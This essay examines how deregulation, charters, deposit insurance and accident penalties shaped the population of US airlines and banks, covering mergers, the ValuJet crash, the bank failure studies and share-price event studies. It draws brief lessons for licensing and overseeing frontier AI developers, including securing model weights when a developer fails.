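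Entry and exit came in waves. From 1984 to 1987, 48 carriers left the industry, many through mergers. The Department of Transportation approved every airline merger it reviewed between 1984 and 1988, according to an essay in The American Prospect. One joined Northwest and Republic, which competed directly at their two main airports, Minneapolis and Detroit. The Department of Justice, which had objected to some of these mergers, took over the reviews in 1988.

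Pan Am and Eastern, two of the most famous airlines, both stopped flying in 1991. They had already been selling off parts of their businesses. United bought Pan Am's routes across the Pacific, then those to London and Latin America. Delta bought Pan Am's transatlantic routes, and American bought Eastern's Latin American ones. Much of the two airlines' business therefore continued under their rivals.

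Another wave of airlines entered the market in the mid-1990s, and American bought the bankrupt TWA in early 2001. The September 11 attacks led to a new round of failures and mergers. The federal government gave airlines $7.4 billion in direct aid and guaranteed $1.6 billion in loans to six of them. America West bought US Airways in 2005. Delta then bought Northwest, United merged with Continental, Southwest bought AirTran, and American merged with US Airways in 2013.

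By about 2017, nine major airlines remained and the four largest carried 76% of domestic passengers, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank. Only one company founded since 2001, Virgin America, had become a major airline, and Alaska Airlines bought it in 2016. Two small airlines, Avelo and Breeze, started in 2021, and Alaska bought Hawaiian in 2024.

### Bankruptcy without closure

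US airlines filed for bankruptcy at least 194 times between 1979 and 2012, according to a trade association's count cited in *Airline Mergers* (Dillingham 2013), Government Accountability Office testimony to the US Senate. A bankruptcy does not always end an airline, because airlines usually file under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. Of the six airlines with at least 5% of domestic traffic in 2011, all but Southwest had been through Chapter 11.

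Dillingham said that most of the 194 bankruptcies involved small airlines that eventually liquidated, whereas Borenstein and Rose wrote that most bankrupt airlines emerged or merged with another. Both could be true if some airlines emerged from bankruptcy and closed a few years later. Either way, large airlines had a good chance of surviving bankruptcy, and small ones did worse.

Bankruptcy can also shift an airline's costs onto others. United and US Airways ended their pension plans while in bankruptcy, which moved $9.7 billion in claims to a federal insurer. Airlines that had kept their pension plans then had to compete with rivals that no longer bore that cost.

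### Why so few newcomers lasted

Many of the newcomers had much lower costs than the older airlines, so Borenstein and Rose find their failure rate puzzling. World Airways could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20% less than American or United, but it still disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the large airlines had advantages largely unrelated to the cost of flying one aircraft.

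The biggest advantage large airlines had over newcomers was the hub, an airport where an airline gathers passengers from many cities and sends them on to others. An airline that flies from its hub to 10 cities can sell tickets between 55 pairs of cities, 45 of which connect through the hub. With 40 cities, it can sell tickets between 820 pairs. Adding a 41st city creates 41 new pairs, so the airline can fill seats on a route that would lose money on its own. A newcomer flying only that route can sell tickets for just one pair. Few airports have room for two large hubs, so most hubs came to have one dominant airline.

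Loyalty schemes made it harder for newcomers to win the most profitable customers. Business travellers earned free flights by staying with one airline while their employers paid for the tickets, and airlines with large networks offered more places to use the points.

Newcomers also depended on their rivals to sell tickets. In the 1980s travel agents sold over 80% of airline tickets, increasingly through computer systems that belonged to airlines, especially American and United. The owners listed competitors' flights less prominently, sometimes on the tenth screen, and often charged newcomers five or ten times as much per booking. New rules in 1984 ended the worst of these practices, but the owners responded by charging everyone high fees. A fee of about $3.50 was 6% of a $59 fare, more than the 5% profit margin that airlines considered good.

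Access to airports was another barrier. In 1985 the FAA let established airlines sell the take-off and landing slots they had received for free at the most congested airports. Around 1990 a well-timed slot at Chicago's O'Hare could cost $5 million or more, and airlines could keep a slot even if they used it only 55% of the time. Many airlines also held long leases on gates. Finally, a large airline could match a newcomer's fare on enough seats to keep its customers, while charging everyone else the full price.

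Much of this detail comes from the essay in The American Prospect, whose author helped deregulate the industry and later lost an airline, Air America. That history gives the author a reason to blame barriers rather than bad decisions. But Borenstein and Rose, who had no such stake, also describe hubs, loyalty schemes and biased reservation systems as advantages for large carriers.

Southwest succeeded by avoiding most of these problems. It used uncongested airports, dominated Love Field in Dallas, and flew short routes, on which few people want to change planes. Low-cost airlines, including Southwest, substantially lowered the average fare on the routes they flew. Their share of domestic seats rose from 23% in 2002 to 33% in 2012, even though most of the low-cost airlines that had ever started were gone.

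### The safety record

Critics of deregulation feared that price competition would push airlines to save money on maintenance and training. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, fitted a trend to accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and found that the rates after 1978 stayed close to it. The total accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, possibly by chance. A defender of deregulation writing for the Cato Institute reported finding no harm in the death rates from 1964 to 1986 despite making "every effort" to do so.

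The causes of accidents are a better test of the critics' fear than the total number of accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, a larger drop than for accidents with other causes. Another study followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Better technology probably accounts for much of the long decline, and the FAA's rules stayed in place, so how much either contributed can't be determined from these results.

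Deregulation also led commuter airlines to replace jets on many routes to small towns. Between 1979 and 1985, 1.27 passengers died per million boardings on commuter airlines, compared with 0.38 on trunk carriers. The gap was smaller on the routes where commuter airlines replaced jets, because the replacements were mostly large commuter airlines and made fewer stops. Oster and Zorn estimated 0.87 deaths per million trips on those airlines and 0.60 on the jets. Driving the same routes would have caused about two deaths per million trips, so people who switched from driving to flying became safer.

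One study estimated that cheaper flights saved 1,700 lives a year by getting people off the roads. Rose thought this implausibly high, since it would mean that nearly all the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. But even an effect one-fifth as large would have saved over 300 people a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any year of the 1980s.

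### Were new or unprofitable airlines more dangerous?

Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, whose results Rose reports, found that the risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period, the risk was about 1 in 12 million on established airlines but 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones.

We can use these figures to split the change in risk the way economists split productivity growth. The risk per million flights fell by 0.26, from 0.40 to 0.14. An overall average of 0.14 implies that the newcomers flew about 5% of flights. Adaptation by the established airlines then lowered the risk by about 0.30, and the entry of new ones raised it by about 0.04, so adaptation accounts for more than the whole gain in safety.

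The newcomers' rate is based on only three crashes that killed passengers, though, each at a different one of the 19 airlines, so one fewer would have cut the rate by roughly a third. Borenstein and Rose, who also reviewed later research, saw little evidence that economic regulation had much effect on safety.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked instead whether airlines with lower profits had more accidents. The study covered 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986, nine of which had entered interstate service after 1978. It modelled the expected number of accidents as

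E(n) = D × exp(a + bm + …)

Here D is the number of flights, m is the airline's profit margin in the previous year, and the remaining terms cover conditions such as flight length, experience and foreign airports. The margin is from the previous year so that losses caused by a crash aren't mistaken for its cause.

Airlines with margins five percentage points higher had about 5% fewer accidents the next year and over 15% fewer fatal accidents. The effect on total accidents is hard to notice. The airlines in the study had about three accidents per million flights in the early 1980s, so an airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect 0.6 accidents a year. A 5% reduction would mean one fewer accident every 33 years.

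The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed for the largest. Rose suggested that large airlines could borrow more easily in bad years and that the FAA may have watched them more closely. If so, inspectors would do more good by spending time on small airlines that were losing money. Rose said the result is not evidence for or against deregulation, because judging deregulation would also require knowing how it changed profits.

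A later study by Peter Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen suspected that managers who could just reach a target were tempted to cut safety spending, perhaps unintentionally. The two studies measure different things, since an airline can miss its target and still be profitable, but they disagree about airlines whose profits collapse.

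### The ValuJet crash

ValuJet, a low-cost airline based in Atlanta, started in 1993 with two aircraft and grew to about fifty in less than three years. On 11 May 1996 one of its planes caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The plane was carrying used oxygen generators in its cargo hold, which produce intense heat when they go off and had been wrongly packed by a maintenance contractor.

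The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, blamed the contractor and ValuJet, which had failed to supervise it. The board also blamed the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold and had not properly monitored ValuJet's maintenance. FAA staff had suggested in February 1996 that ValuJet might need to be recertified from the beginning, but the FAA did not ground the airline until June. ValuJet resumed flying in September.

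ValuJet's safety certificate remained in force throughout, but the FAA had not kept up with an airline that had grown to 25 times its original size. ValuJet's use of outside contractors made this worse, because the FAA also had to oversee work done at other companies.

Congress responded in 1996 by removing the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties, since critics thought it conflicted with policing airlines. The FAA later required fire protection in the cargo holds and introduced a new inspection system to find weaknesses in how airlines managed safety, as well as individual violations. The system began with the ten largest airlines, which carried most passengers. This was an odd response to the crash of a small, fast-growing airline, and Rose's results suggested that the risk from weak finances was greater at smaller airlines.

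ValuJet merged with the owner of a smaller airline, AirTran, in 1997 and took the AirTran name. It is one of the two survivors among the airlines that entered in 1993–95, so a list of survivors does not show which airlines had been safe.

The long-term improvement in safety continued. Only two passengers died in accidents on US airlines between February 2009, when a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people, and January 2025, when an airliner collided with an army helicopter in Washington, killing 67. Regional carriers operated both the Buffalo and Washington flights under a larger airline's name.

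### Were passengers better off?

Defenders of deregulation point to cheaper fares, which in 2011 were 26% below what the Board's old formula would have given, a saving of about $31 billion. Borenstein and Rose show that this figure depends on the formula's assumption that aircraft are 55% full. In 2011 they were 83% full, and spreading the costs over the extra passengers lowers the formula fare by 27%, which eliminates the saving. This adjustment seems to understate the benefit of deregulation, since airlines had flown half-empty aircraft largely because the Board stopped them from cutting fares. But fares had already been falling by 2.1% a year in the decade before 1978, about as fast as in the decade after.

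Critics point to the shrinking number of airlines. The American Antitrust Institute's *Delivering the Benefits?* (2013) argued that merged airlines had dropped routes and that promised savings had not fully appeared. Dillingham calculated that the merger of American and US Airways would remove a significant competitor from 1,665 pairs of airports, affecting 53 million passengers, and add one to only 210. Most of the affected routes would still have had other competitors.

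The number of airlines in the country is a poor measure of how many a passenger can choose from. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms. On the average route, this measure fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986, then rose to about 0.46 in 2008–11. The average route was therefore still less concentrated than in 1980, although most of the airlines of 1980 had gone. GAO found that the busiest markets had between 4.3 and 4.5 significant competitors throughout 2007–12, despite several large mergers, while the number in the least busy markets fell from 3.3 to 3.

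Brookings' *The American Airlines-US Airways Merger in an Evolving Airline Industry* describes an earlier simulation in which most large airlines disappeared but fares rose by only about 8%, because Southwest expanded into the gaps. By 2013 nearly all the airlines that disappeared in the simulation had done so in reality or were about to. Dillingham was less confident about fares, because Southwest had slowed its expansion and bought one of its main low-cost rivals.

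On balance, passengers on busy routes probably gained, and the case that passengers in small cities did is weaker. The defenders are right that a few large airlines can still compete, but their argument holds only if some airline can move in when fares rise. Far fewer new airlines have been able to do so since 2001.

### What the airline case suggests for AI

The airline record is good evidence that a government can open an industry to newcomers without making it less safe, as long as it still requires a separate safety certificate. Passengers could not have replaced the certificate by choosing the safest airline, because they had no way to tell which one it was. *Airline Safety*, a study from around the time of deregulation, compared the fatal accident records of the 18 main domestic airlines and found that they differed by less than chance alone would produce.

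Frontier AI has no equivalent of the FAA's certificate, and a regulator licensing developers would have to start without the decades of experience the FAA had by 1978. The ValuJet case also suggests that checking a firm when it enters is not enough if it then grows quickly. An AI developer can grow much faster than an airline, because it does not need to buy an aircraft and train a crew for every few hundred customers.

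The FAA also had many accidents and minor incidents to learn from. The airlines in Rose's study averaged more than one accident a year each, and only about one in eight accidents was fatal. In the early 1980s, airlines had nearly thirty reported incidents without serious injuries for every accident. Investigators could recover the wreckage and establish the cause, and the FAA could change the rules before the same fault killed many more people. When an AI system causes harm, investigators may not find a clear cause, and the most serious failure might come before there have been enough smaller ones to learn from.

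## How have charters and deposit insurance shaped the population of US banks?

When charters were easy to get, thousands of small American banks opened and thousands failed. After the federal government began to insure deposits in 1933, both entry and failure became rare for about forty years. Failures rose again in the 1980s. Since 2010 banks have disappeared mostly by merging, and hardly any have opened.

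### The levers

A bank's founder usually needs both a charter and deposit insurance. The charter comes from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then decides whether to insure the new bank's deposits, and few banks can attract ordinary savers without insurance.

Once a bank opens, it must keep a minimum amount of capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank that has lent $100 million, using $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital, can lose $8 million before its depositors are at risk. Government examiners inspect banks' accounts and can order a weak bank to raise capital or stop growing. Branching laws, now mostly gone, controlled how many offices a bank could have and where.

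If a bank runs out of capital, the authority that chartered it closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC usually sells the deposits and some of the loans to another bank. Okaz's *أمريكا* (2026), a list in a Saudi newspaper, shows that all seven US banks that failed between January and 27 November 2026 went to a buyer. The smallest had $3.7 million in assets and the largest, United Fidelity, had $5.9 billion.

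Charters affect the rate at which banks are founded, and supervision and closure affect their mortality. Deposit insurance weakens the selection that depositors would otherwise carry out.

### Easy entry and mass failure

Before the Civil War, several states let anyone who met a fixed list of conditions open a bank. In Illinois, 91 of 112 such banks closed between 1851 and 1861 without being able to redeem their banknotes at face value. The economists Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber blamed one of the conditions rather than easy entry. Banks had to back their notes with long-term bonds, so a fall in bond prices hurt them all at once.

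By the early 1920s the United States had roughly 30,000 banks, many of them with a single office in a farming county. Thousands closed during the farm slump of that decade, and about 9,000 more closed between 1930 and 1933. Of the 193 state-chartered banks in the Chicago area in June 1929, only 35 survived to June 1933. Calomiris and Mason studied the Chicago panic and concluded that the banks that failed were weaker than the others when asset prices fell. They found little sign that panic alone caused sound banks to fail, partly because solvent banks helped each other.

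The United States had 14,277 commercial banks in July 1941, according to FRED Trends' *Number of Commercial Banks in the United States*, a copy of a Federal Reserve series. That was about half the number of twenty years earlier, and it stayed near that level for decades. Regulators granted charters sparingly and considered whether a town needed another bank. From the Second World War through the 1970s, no more than ten banks failed in any year.

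### The savings and loan crisis and after

Failures became common again in the 1980s. Savings and loan associations had made long mortgages at low fixed rates, and when interest rates rose they had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned. Regulators let many insolvent associations stay open, hoping they would recover, and insured savers kept depositing money in them. Commercial banks also lost money on farm, oil and property loans, and 206 of them failed in 1989.

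The FDIC's *Statistics at a Glance* records another 418 bank failures and 416 savings association failures from 1990 to 1992, at an estimated cost of $42 billion. Adding up the yearly figures for banks and savings institutions in this table and a later edition gives a combined total of 15,158 institutions at the end of 1990.

| Years | New | Merged | Failed | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
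| 1991–2007 | 2,548 | 8,454 | 576 | 8,534 |
| 2008–2010 | 139 | 666 | 322 | 7,658 |
| 2011–2025 | 81 | 2,974 | 223 | 4,336 |

Mergers removed about ten times as many banks as failures did over the whole period. Many of the mergers in the 1990s joined banks that already had the same owner. A group that had needed a separate bank in each state could combine them once the law allowed branches across state lines. These mergers reduced density without removing an independent competitor.

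The failures of 2008 to 2010 cost the insurance fund about $58 billion, and the fund had a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. The FDIC also assisted 13 institutions in 2008 and 2009 to keep them from failing. These held about $3.2 trillion in assets, nearly six times as much as the 165 institutions that failed in those two years. Institutional selection was much harsher on small banks than on large ones. Correia, Luck and Verner, whose study of bank failure is discussed below, think the assisted banks would probably have failed without help.

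Five banks failed in 2023. Their combined assets of $553 billion slightly exceeded those of all 165 banks that failed in 2008 and 2009, before adjusting for inflation. Three of the five were among the four largest bank failures in American history, and each suffered a massive run first, according to American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags*. The government protected even deposits above the insurance limit at two of those three, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank.

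### Where did the new banks go?

About 150 US banks opened each year between 1991 and 2007, but an average of only five a year opened from 2011 to 2025. If banks had kept opening at the earlier rate, about 2,200 more would have opened by 2025, equal to two thirds of the fall in the number of banks since 2010. That overstates the effect, because some of those banks would have merged or failed. Even so, the lack of new banks probably contributed about as much to the decline as the mergers that commentators usually blame.

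In an OCC (2026) release, Jonathan Gould, the current Comptroller of the Currency, blamed regulators, claiming that for more than a decade they had signalled that applicants "need not apply". The release says the agency received fewer than four applications a year on average from 2011 to 2014. OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) shows only three applications in those four years combined.

Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, reports research suggesting that the decline in new banks began well before 2008 and that even sharp deregulation would not restore the old level. The OCC's figures support the early start, since applications for national charters peaked at 138 in 1998 and never passed 57 a year between 2002 and 2008. But the FDIC's totals, which include state banks, do not support it, since the number of new institutions rose from 94 in 2002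 to 194 in 2006.

Low profits are another possible explanation. Profits collapsed in 2008 and stayed low for some years, which would discourage founders. But only eight banks opened in 2018, when the industry's return on equity had recovered to 12.0%, close to the 12.3% of 2006. Large banks dominate that average, so a small new bank's prospects may have been worse than it suggests. Still, regulation or its costs are probably part of the explanation.

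Applications have since recovered somewhat. The OCC received 18 in 2025, as many as in the previous four years together, and 22 more by 5 August 2026. More than half of these 40 applicants planned some business in digital assets (OCC, *Comptroller Gould Discusses Digital Asset Innovation, GENIUS Next Steps*, 2026). Many want a national trust charter, which does not allow a bank to take deposits or make ordinary loans (Banking Dive, 2025). *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a community bankers' association has challenged the OCC's rule on these charters. It also describes a faster FDIC process that aims to give applicants a conditional answer on insurance within 120 days.

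So far the applications have hardly changed the number of banks. In the first quarter of 2026, three banks opened, one failed and 54 merged with others, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026). By the third quarter, 4,205 insured institutions remained.

### What insurance does to depositors

Suppose a bank with $8 million of capital can make safe loans that earn $1 million for certain, or back a venture that is equally likely to gain $12 million or lose $14 million. The venture loses $1 million on average, but if it fails, the shareholders lose only their $8 million and someone else bears the other $6 million. The shareholders therefore gain $2 million on average, twice what the safe loans would earn them.

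Uninsured depositors who understood this would either withdraw their money or ask for enough extra interest to cover their expected loss of $3 million, and the venture would no longer be worthwhile for the shareholders. Insured depositors have no reason to do either, so the insurer bears the expected loss.

The effect of deposit insurance is hard to measure in a country where every bank has it. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) compares insured banks with uninsured ones nearby before 1920, when a handful of states introduced insurance schemes at different dates and for only some of their banks. The insured banks increased their risk of insolvency and took deposits from their neighbours.

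The First World War had pushed up farm prices, and deposits flowed most strongly to insured banks in the counties that gained most. The banks lent this money, which helped inflate the boom. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insured banking systems collapsed with especially high losses, and the insurance schemes could not pay depositors in full. Selection during the boom therefore favored riskier banks, which took market share from more cautious ones years before any bank closed.

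State insurance schemes were small and covered banks that depended on the same crops, so they were much more fragile than a national one. No one has lost insured deposits under the federal scheme. It began as a temporary measure with a limit of $2,500, about $46,000 in 2016 money, as Calomiris and Jaremski note in a policy brief. The limit is now $250,000, and at the end of 2025 the FDIC insured $10.8 trillion with a fund of $154 billion. A stronger guarantee protects savers better but gives them even less reason to monitor their bank, so regulators have to rely on capital rules and examiners instead.

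### What a scarce charter is worth

Deposit insurance may encourage banks to take excessive risks, yet American banks were very safe for the first decades after 1933. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that banks were careful because they had valuable charters to lose. Limits on entry, branching and interest rates meant that a bank with a charter could expect years of comfortable profits, and a bank that failed lost its charter along with its capital.

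In the example above, let K be the capital, V the value of the charter, G the gain if the venture succeeds, p the probability that it does, and S the profit on safe loans. The shareholders do better with the venture if

pG − (1 − p)(K + V) > S

If p is 0.5 and, in millions of dollars, G is 12, K is 8 and S is 1, the venture is attractive only if V is below $2 million. A bank whose charter is worth $5 million will make the safe loans. If competition reduces the charter's value to $1 million, the bank's managers will gamble. Raising K to $10 million would stop them even if the charter were worth nothing, so a regulator who allows more banks to enter can offset the added incentive to gamble by requiring more capital.

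Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, when states relaxed their limits on bank expansion and money market funds began to compete for savings. Banks with more valuable market positions held more capital and paid less to borrow, which suggests that lenders thought them safer. Good management could explain both a bank's high market value and its caution, and later studies had mixed results. The idea still explains the timing of the trouble better than deposit insurance alone, because the insurance was in place long before the trouble began.

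### Could anyone see the failures coming?

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), the largest study of American bank failure, covers 37,361 banks between 1863 and 2024, of which 5,120 failed. Before failing, banks typically grew fast, then suffered rising loan losses and came to depend on expensive funding that lenders withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Banks in the worst 5% for both insolvency risk and reliance on such funding had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years, 10 to 25 times the average.

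Correia and colleagues measured how well banks' published accounts predict failure within a year. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bank that failed had looked riskier than a randomly chosen bank that did not fail. Guessing would give 50%. The AUC was 86% before deposit insurance and between 90% and 95% in the modern period.

Even a test with an AUC of 93% gives a supervisor many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 4,000 banks will fail next year, and the test catches 16 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones, which is about what that AUC allows. The test flags 414 banks, and 398 of them will survive. It is useful for choosing which banks to examine, but a flag alone is a poor reason to close a bank.

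The study also found that before federal insurance, deposits fell by an average of 13% just before a bank failed, compared with 2% once insurance was in place. But most of the banks that suffered runs were already insolvent. Runs on weak but solvent banks account for less than 8% of the early failures if closing a bank destroys none of its value, and for 22% if it destroys a fifth. Correia and colleagues did not count banks that suspended payments in a panic and later reopened without a receiver, so the study is less informative about the harm that runs did to banks that survived them.

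If public accounts showed that a bank was weak a year or more before it failed, then neither depositors nor supervisors were acting on them quickly. Selection usually eliminated the weak banks, but it did so late. The delay existed even before 1933, when depositors had their own money at stake, so insurance can't be the only reason for it. *Bank Failures*, a 2026 review by Correia and colleagues, adds that the same accounts predict waves of failures.

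Examiners can also watch the wrong figures. Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* (2026) reports that the FDIC's list of problem banks shrank from 47 to 39 in the third quarter of 2026, while banks' unrealised losses on bonds and other securities reached $486 billion, about three times the size of the insurance fund. Those losses may never matter, because banks do not have to sell the securities. But Silicon Valley Bank had similar losses and had to sell when its depositors left.

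### Letting better banks grow

Competition might make banks reckless, as Keeley argued, but it might also move business to better-run banks. The economists Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan studied the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s, when one state after another let banks open branches statewide. They found that loan losses and operating costs fell sharply afterwards, and concluded that this was mainly because better-run banks grew at the expense of weaker rivals that the old laws had protected.

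This is the between-firm term in the economists' decomposition. States may have been more likely to change the law after a few bad years, in which case loan losses would have fallen somewhat anyway. Even so, this is the clearest case in banking of a government improving a population by removing a rule that protected its weak members.

The two findings are compatible. Branching let good banks win customers, and a lower charter value gave the banks that lost them less reason to be careful. To get the first effect without the second, a government would need capital rules strict enough to restrain the losing banks and examiners willing to close them before they gambled.

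Illinois tightly limited bank branches for most of the twentieth century, so its banks competed mainly with others nearby. Barnett and Hansen (1996), in *The Red Queen in organizational evolution*, used these banks' records to test whether competition makes the survivors stronger. A bank that loses customers looks for ways to improve, and if it succeeds it becomes a tougher rival, so its neighbours have to improve too. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

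Banks that had recently faced competition were less likely to fail, but competition in the distant past made failure more likely, apparently because banks had learned lessons that no longer applied. Facing many rivals of different ages also hurt banks. Learning seems to explain the effects of recent and past competition better than the idea that competition simply killed weak banks and left strong ones, because old competition would then have left strong survivors too, and it did not.

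Barnett adds in *The Red Queen among Organizations* that survivors become stronger only in the kind of market where they succeeded, although managers often believe their experience will carry over. This may have left banks badly prepared for the 1980s after forty years of fixed interest rates and restricted entry. Later work on Illinois banks from 1900 to 1993 found that the process that strengthened survivors also raised barriers to newcomers.

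### Why new banks fail

New banks lose money at first because they have staff and premises before they have many loans. Their risk of failure follows the adolescence pattern that researchers found among small firms in Munich, starting low and then rising, and it eventually falls to that of established banks. For banks, though, a regulator sets the minimum length of the early low-risk period by deciding how much capital a founder must raise.

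Fast growth, risky loans concentrated in a few fields, reliance on purchased funds and high overheads endanger all banks, but the same mistake is more likely to make a young bank fail. The year of founding also matters, since banks that opened in 1980 and 1981 failed about as often as small established banks, unlike those that opened later in the decade. National banks failed no more often than state banks, although the OCC had made its charters easier to get, which suggests that it admitted more banks without lowering their quality. New banks failed more often in states that restricted their sale to other banks, presumably because some owners could not find a buyer in time.

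### The trade-off

When a government limits bank charters, fewer banks fail, partly because there are fewer fragile young banks and partly because existing banks have more to lose. But fewer new banks enter, and weak banks keep customers whom better ones would have served. Guarantees stop panics, but they also let weak banks go on raising money after informed lenders would have stopped. These policies may make banking look safer than it is. According to Correia and colleagues, 19% of national banks failed at some point between 1863 and 1934, and 13% of commercial banks between 1935 and 2023. The improvement is smaller than the low failure rates of the 1950s and 1960s would suggest. Many failures came after those decades, and the insurer and sometimes taxpayers paid for them.

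The nearest thing to capital for an AI developer would be money or insurance set aside for harm its models cause, so that its investors lose first and have a reason to be careful. This could work for ordinary accidents, but no fund could cover the worst ones. An examiner would need regular access to training runs, test results and incident reports, because a developer has nothing like a balance sheet from which outsiders could predict trouble a year ahead. Closure would be the hardest part to copy. The FDIC can move a failed bank's customers to a buyer over a weekend, and each loan it sells has only one owner. A failed developer's model weights are a file that creditors will want to sell to the highest bidder and that a departing employee could copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the staff who watched for misuse. A receiver would have to secure the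 weights on the first day and keep paying the people who guard them. It would then have to move customers to another service and decide whether to sell, store or delete the model, preferably under a plan the developer wrote while it still had money.

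## Do accidents drive unsafe firms out of business?

Accidents rarely drive unsafe firms out of business. For that to happen, customers or investors have to react, the firm has to lose more than it saved by being careless, and the loss has to be large enough to affect whether the firm survives. Studies of airlines and chemical companies find that customers or investors do react, but that the loss is usually small. In a large study of employers in Oregon, firms whose workers got hurt generally outlasted firms whose workers did not.

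### Measuring the penalty with share prices

Most of the evidence comes from event studies, which estimate what an accident cost a firm's shareholders. Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any accident, so researchers first work out how the firm's shares normally move with the market:

R = α + βR_m + ε

R is the return on the firm's shares on a given day and R_m is the market's return that day. The coefficient β measures how strongly the shares follow the market, α is their average return apart from that, and ε is the remainder. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, estimated α and β from returns 190 to 10 days before each accident. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return the equation predicts.

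Suppose a firm worth $20 billion has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. On the day of an explosion its shares fall 3% while the market falls 1%. The equation predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%, and the accident appears to have cost shareholders $360 million.

The share price reaction to a single accident is hard to interpret, because a share can easily move 2% in a day for some other reason. Averaging over 64 accidents cuts that noise by a factor of eight, so a loss of 1% becomes visible. The method captures only costs that investors expect shareholders to bear, which leaves out insured damage and most harm to other people. It also works only for companies with listed shares. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna began with about 200 explosions and dropped two thirds of them, because the sites belonged to state-owned companies, illegal factories and others without listed shares. Some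 of the most careless operators are probably in that group.

### Airline crashes

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied how crashes affected demand and share prices. Across the 67 crashes of US commercial airlines in their share-price sample, from 1960 to 1985, the airlines lost a statistically significant amount of value, but the loss was quite small relative to what the crashes cost society. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna report the loss as $38,000, in 1985 dollars, for each death or serious injury.

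Insurance pays most of the direct costs of a crash, so an airline's main uninsured risk is losing passengers. Borenstein and Zimmerman found little or no such loss before deregulation and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* summarises their estimate as a temporary loss of 10–15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's. The true effect could be somewhat larger, since an airline may cut fares after a crash to keep its seats full.

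Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage reports a study covering 1981 to 1999 in which an airline that had an accident lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average, or more than half a month's business in total. Other airlines also temporarily lost about 5%, because some people stopped flying. A crash can therefore hurt careful airlines too, reducing their advantage over the careless one.

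Investors may distinguish between airlines that caused a crash and those that did not. Researchers usually cite a 1989 study by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney for the finding that share prices fell only when the airline was at fault. Establishing fault takes time, though, and other firms can suffer in the meantime. *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) found that the makers of a crashed aircraft's engines lost an average of 1.64% of their value in a day. Their income also fell in the following months, whether or not the engines had contributed to the crash.

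Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubted that even large falls in share prices make airlines safer. They attributed the falls to investors using airline shares as short-term investments, and concluded that the losses did not give airlines a direct motive to improve safety.

### Explosions and pollution

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. The 38 companies responsible lost an average of 1.3% of their value, or $306 million, over two days, but only ten of the 64 losses were statistically significant on their own. Each death or serious injury added about $164 million to the loss, and a toxic release added about $1 billion, although the margin of error on that last estimate runs from $190 million to $1.82 billion.

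The $164 million per casualty is more than 4,000 times the airline figure, and a real difference that large between the industries is hard to believe. The estimate comes from fitting a straight line through accidents that mostly hurt few people. The worst, the 2001 explosion at a Total subsidiary in Toulouse, killed 30 people and injured 2,500. At $164 million each, the deaths alone would have cost Total's shareholders $4.9 billion, but Capelle-Blancard and Laguna put the market's reaction to that explosion, and to BP's refinery explosion in Texas in 2005, at about $3 billion, or 3% of the companies' value. The safer conclusion is that investors punish serious accidents more than minor ones.

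Companies that had already had several similar accidents also lost more value, and the difference persisted for six months. Such losses could select for safety if they were large enough. But small companies lost a larger percentage of their value than big ones, so accidents may also favour big companies.

Much larger losses are rare. Union Carbide lost 27% of its value in the month after gas from its plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, and Exxon lost about 9% in the three weeks after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, but neither company closed.

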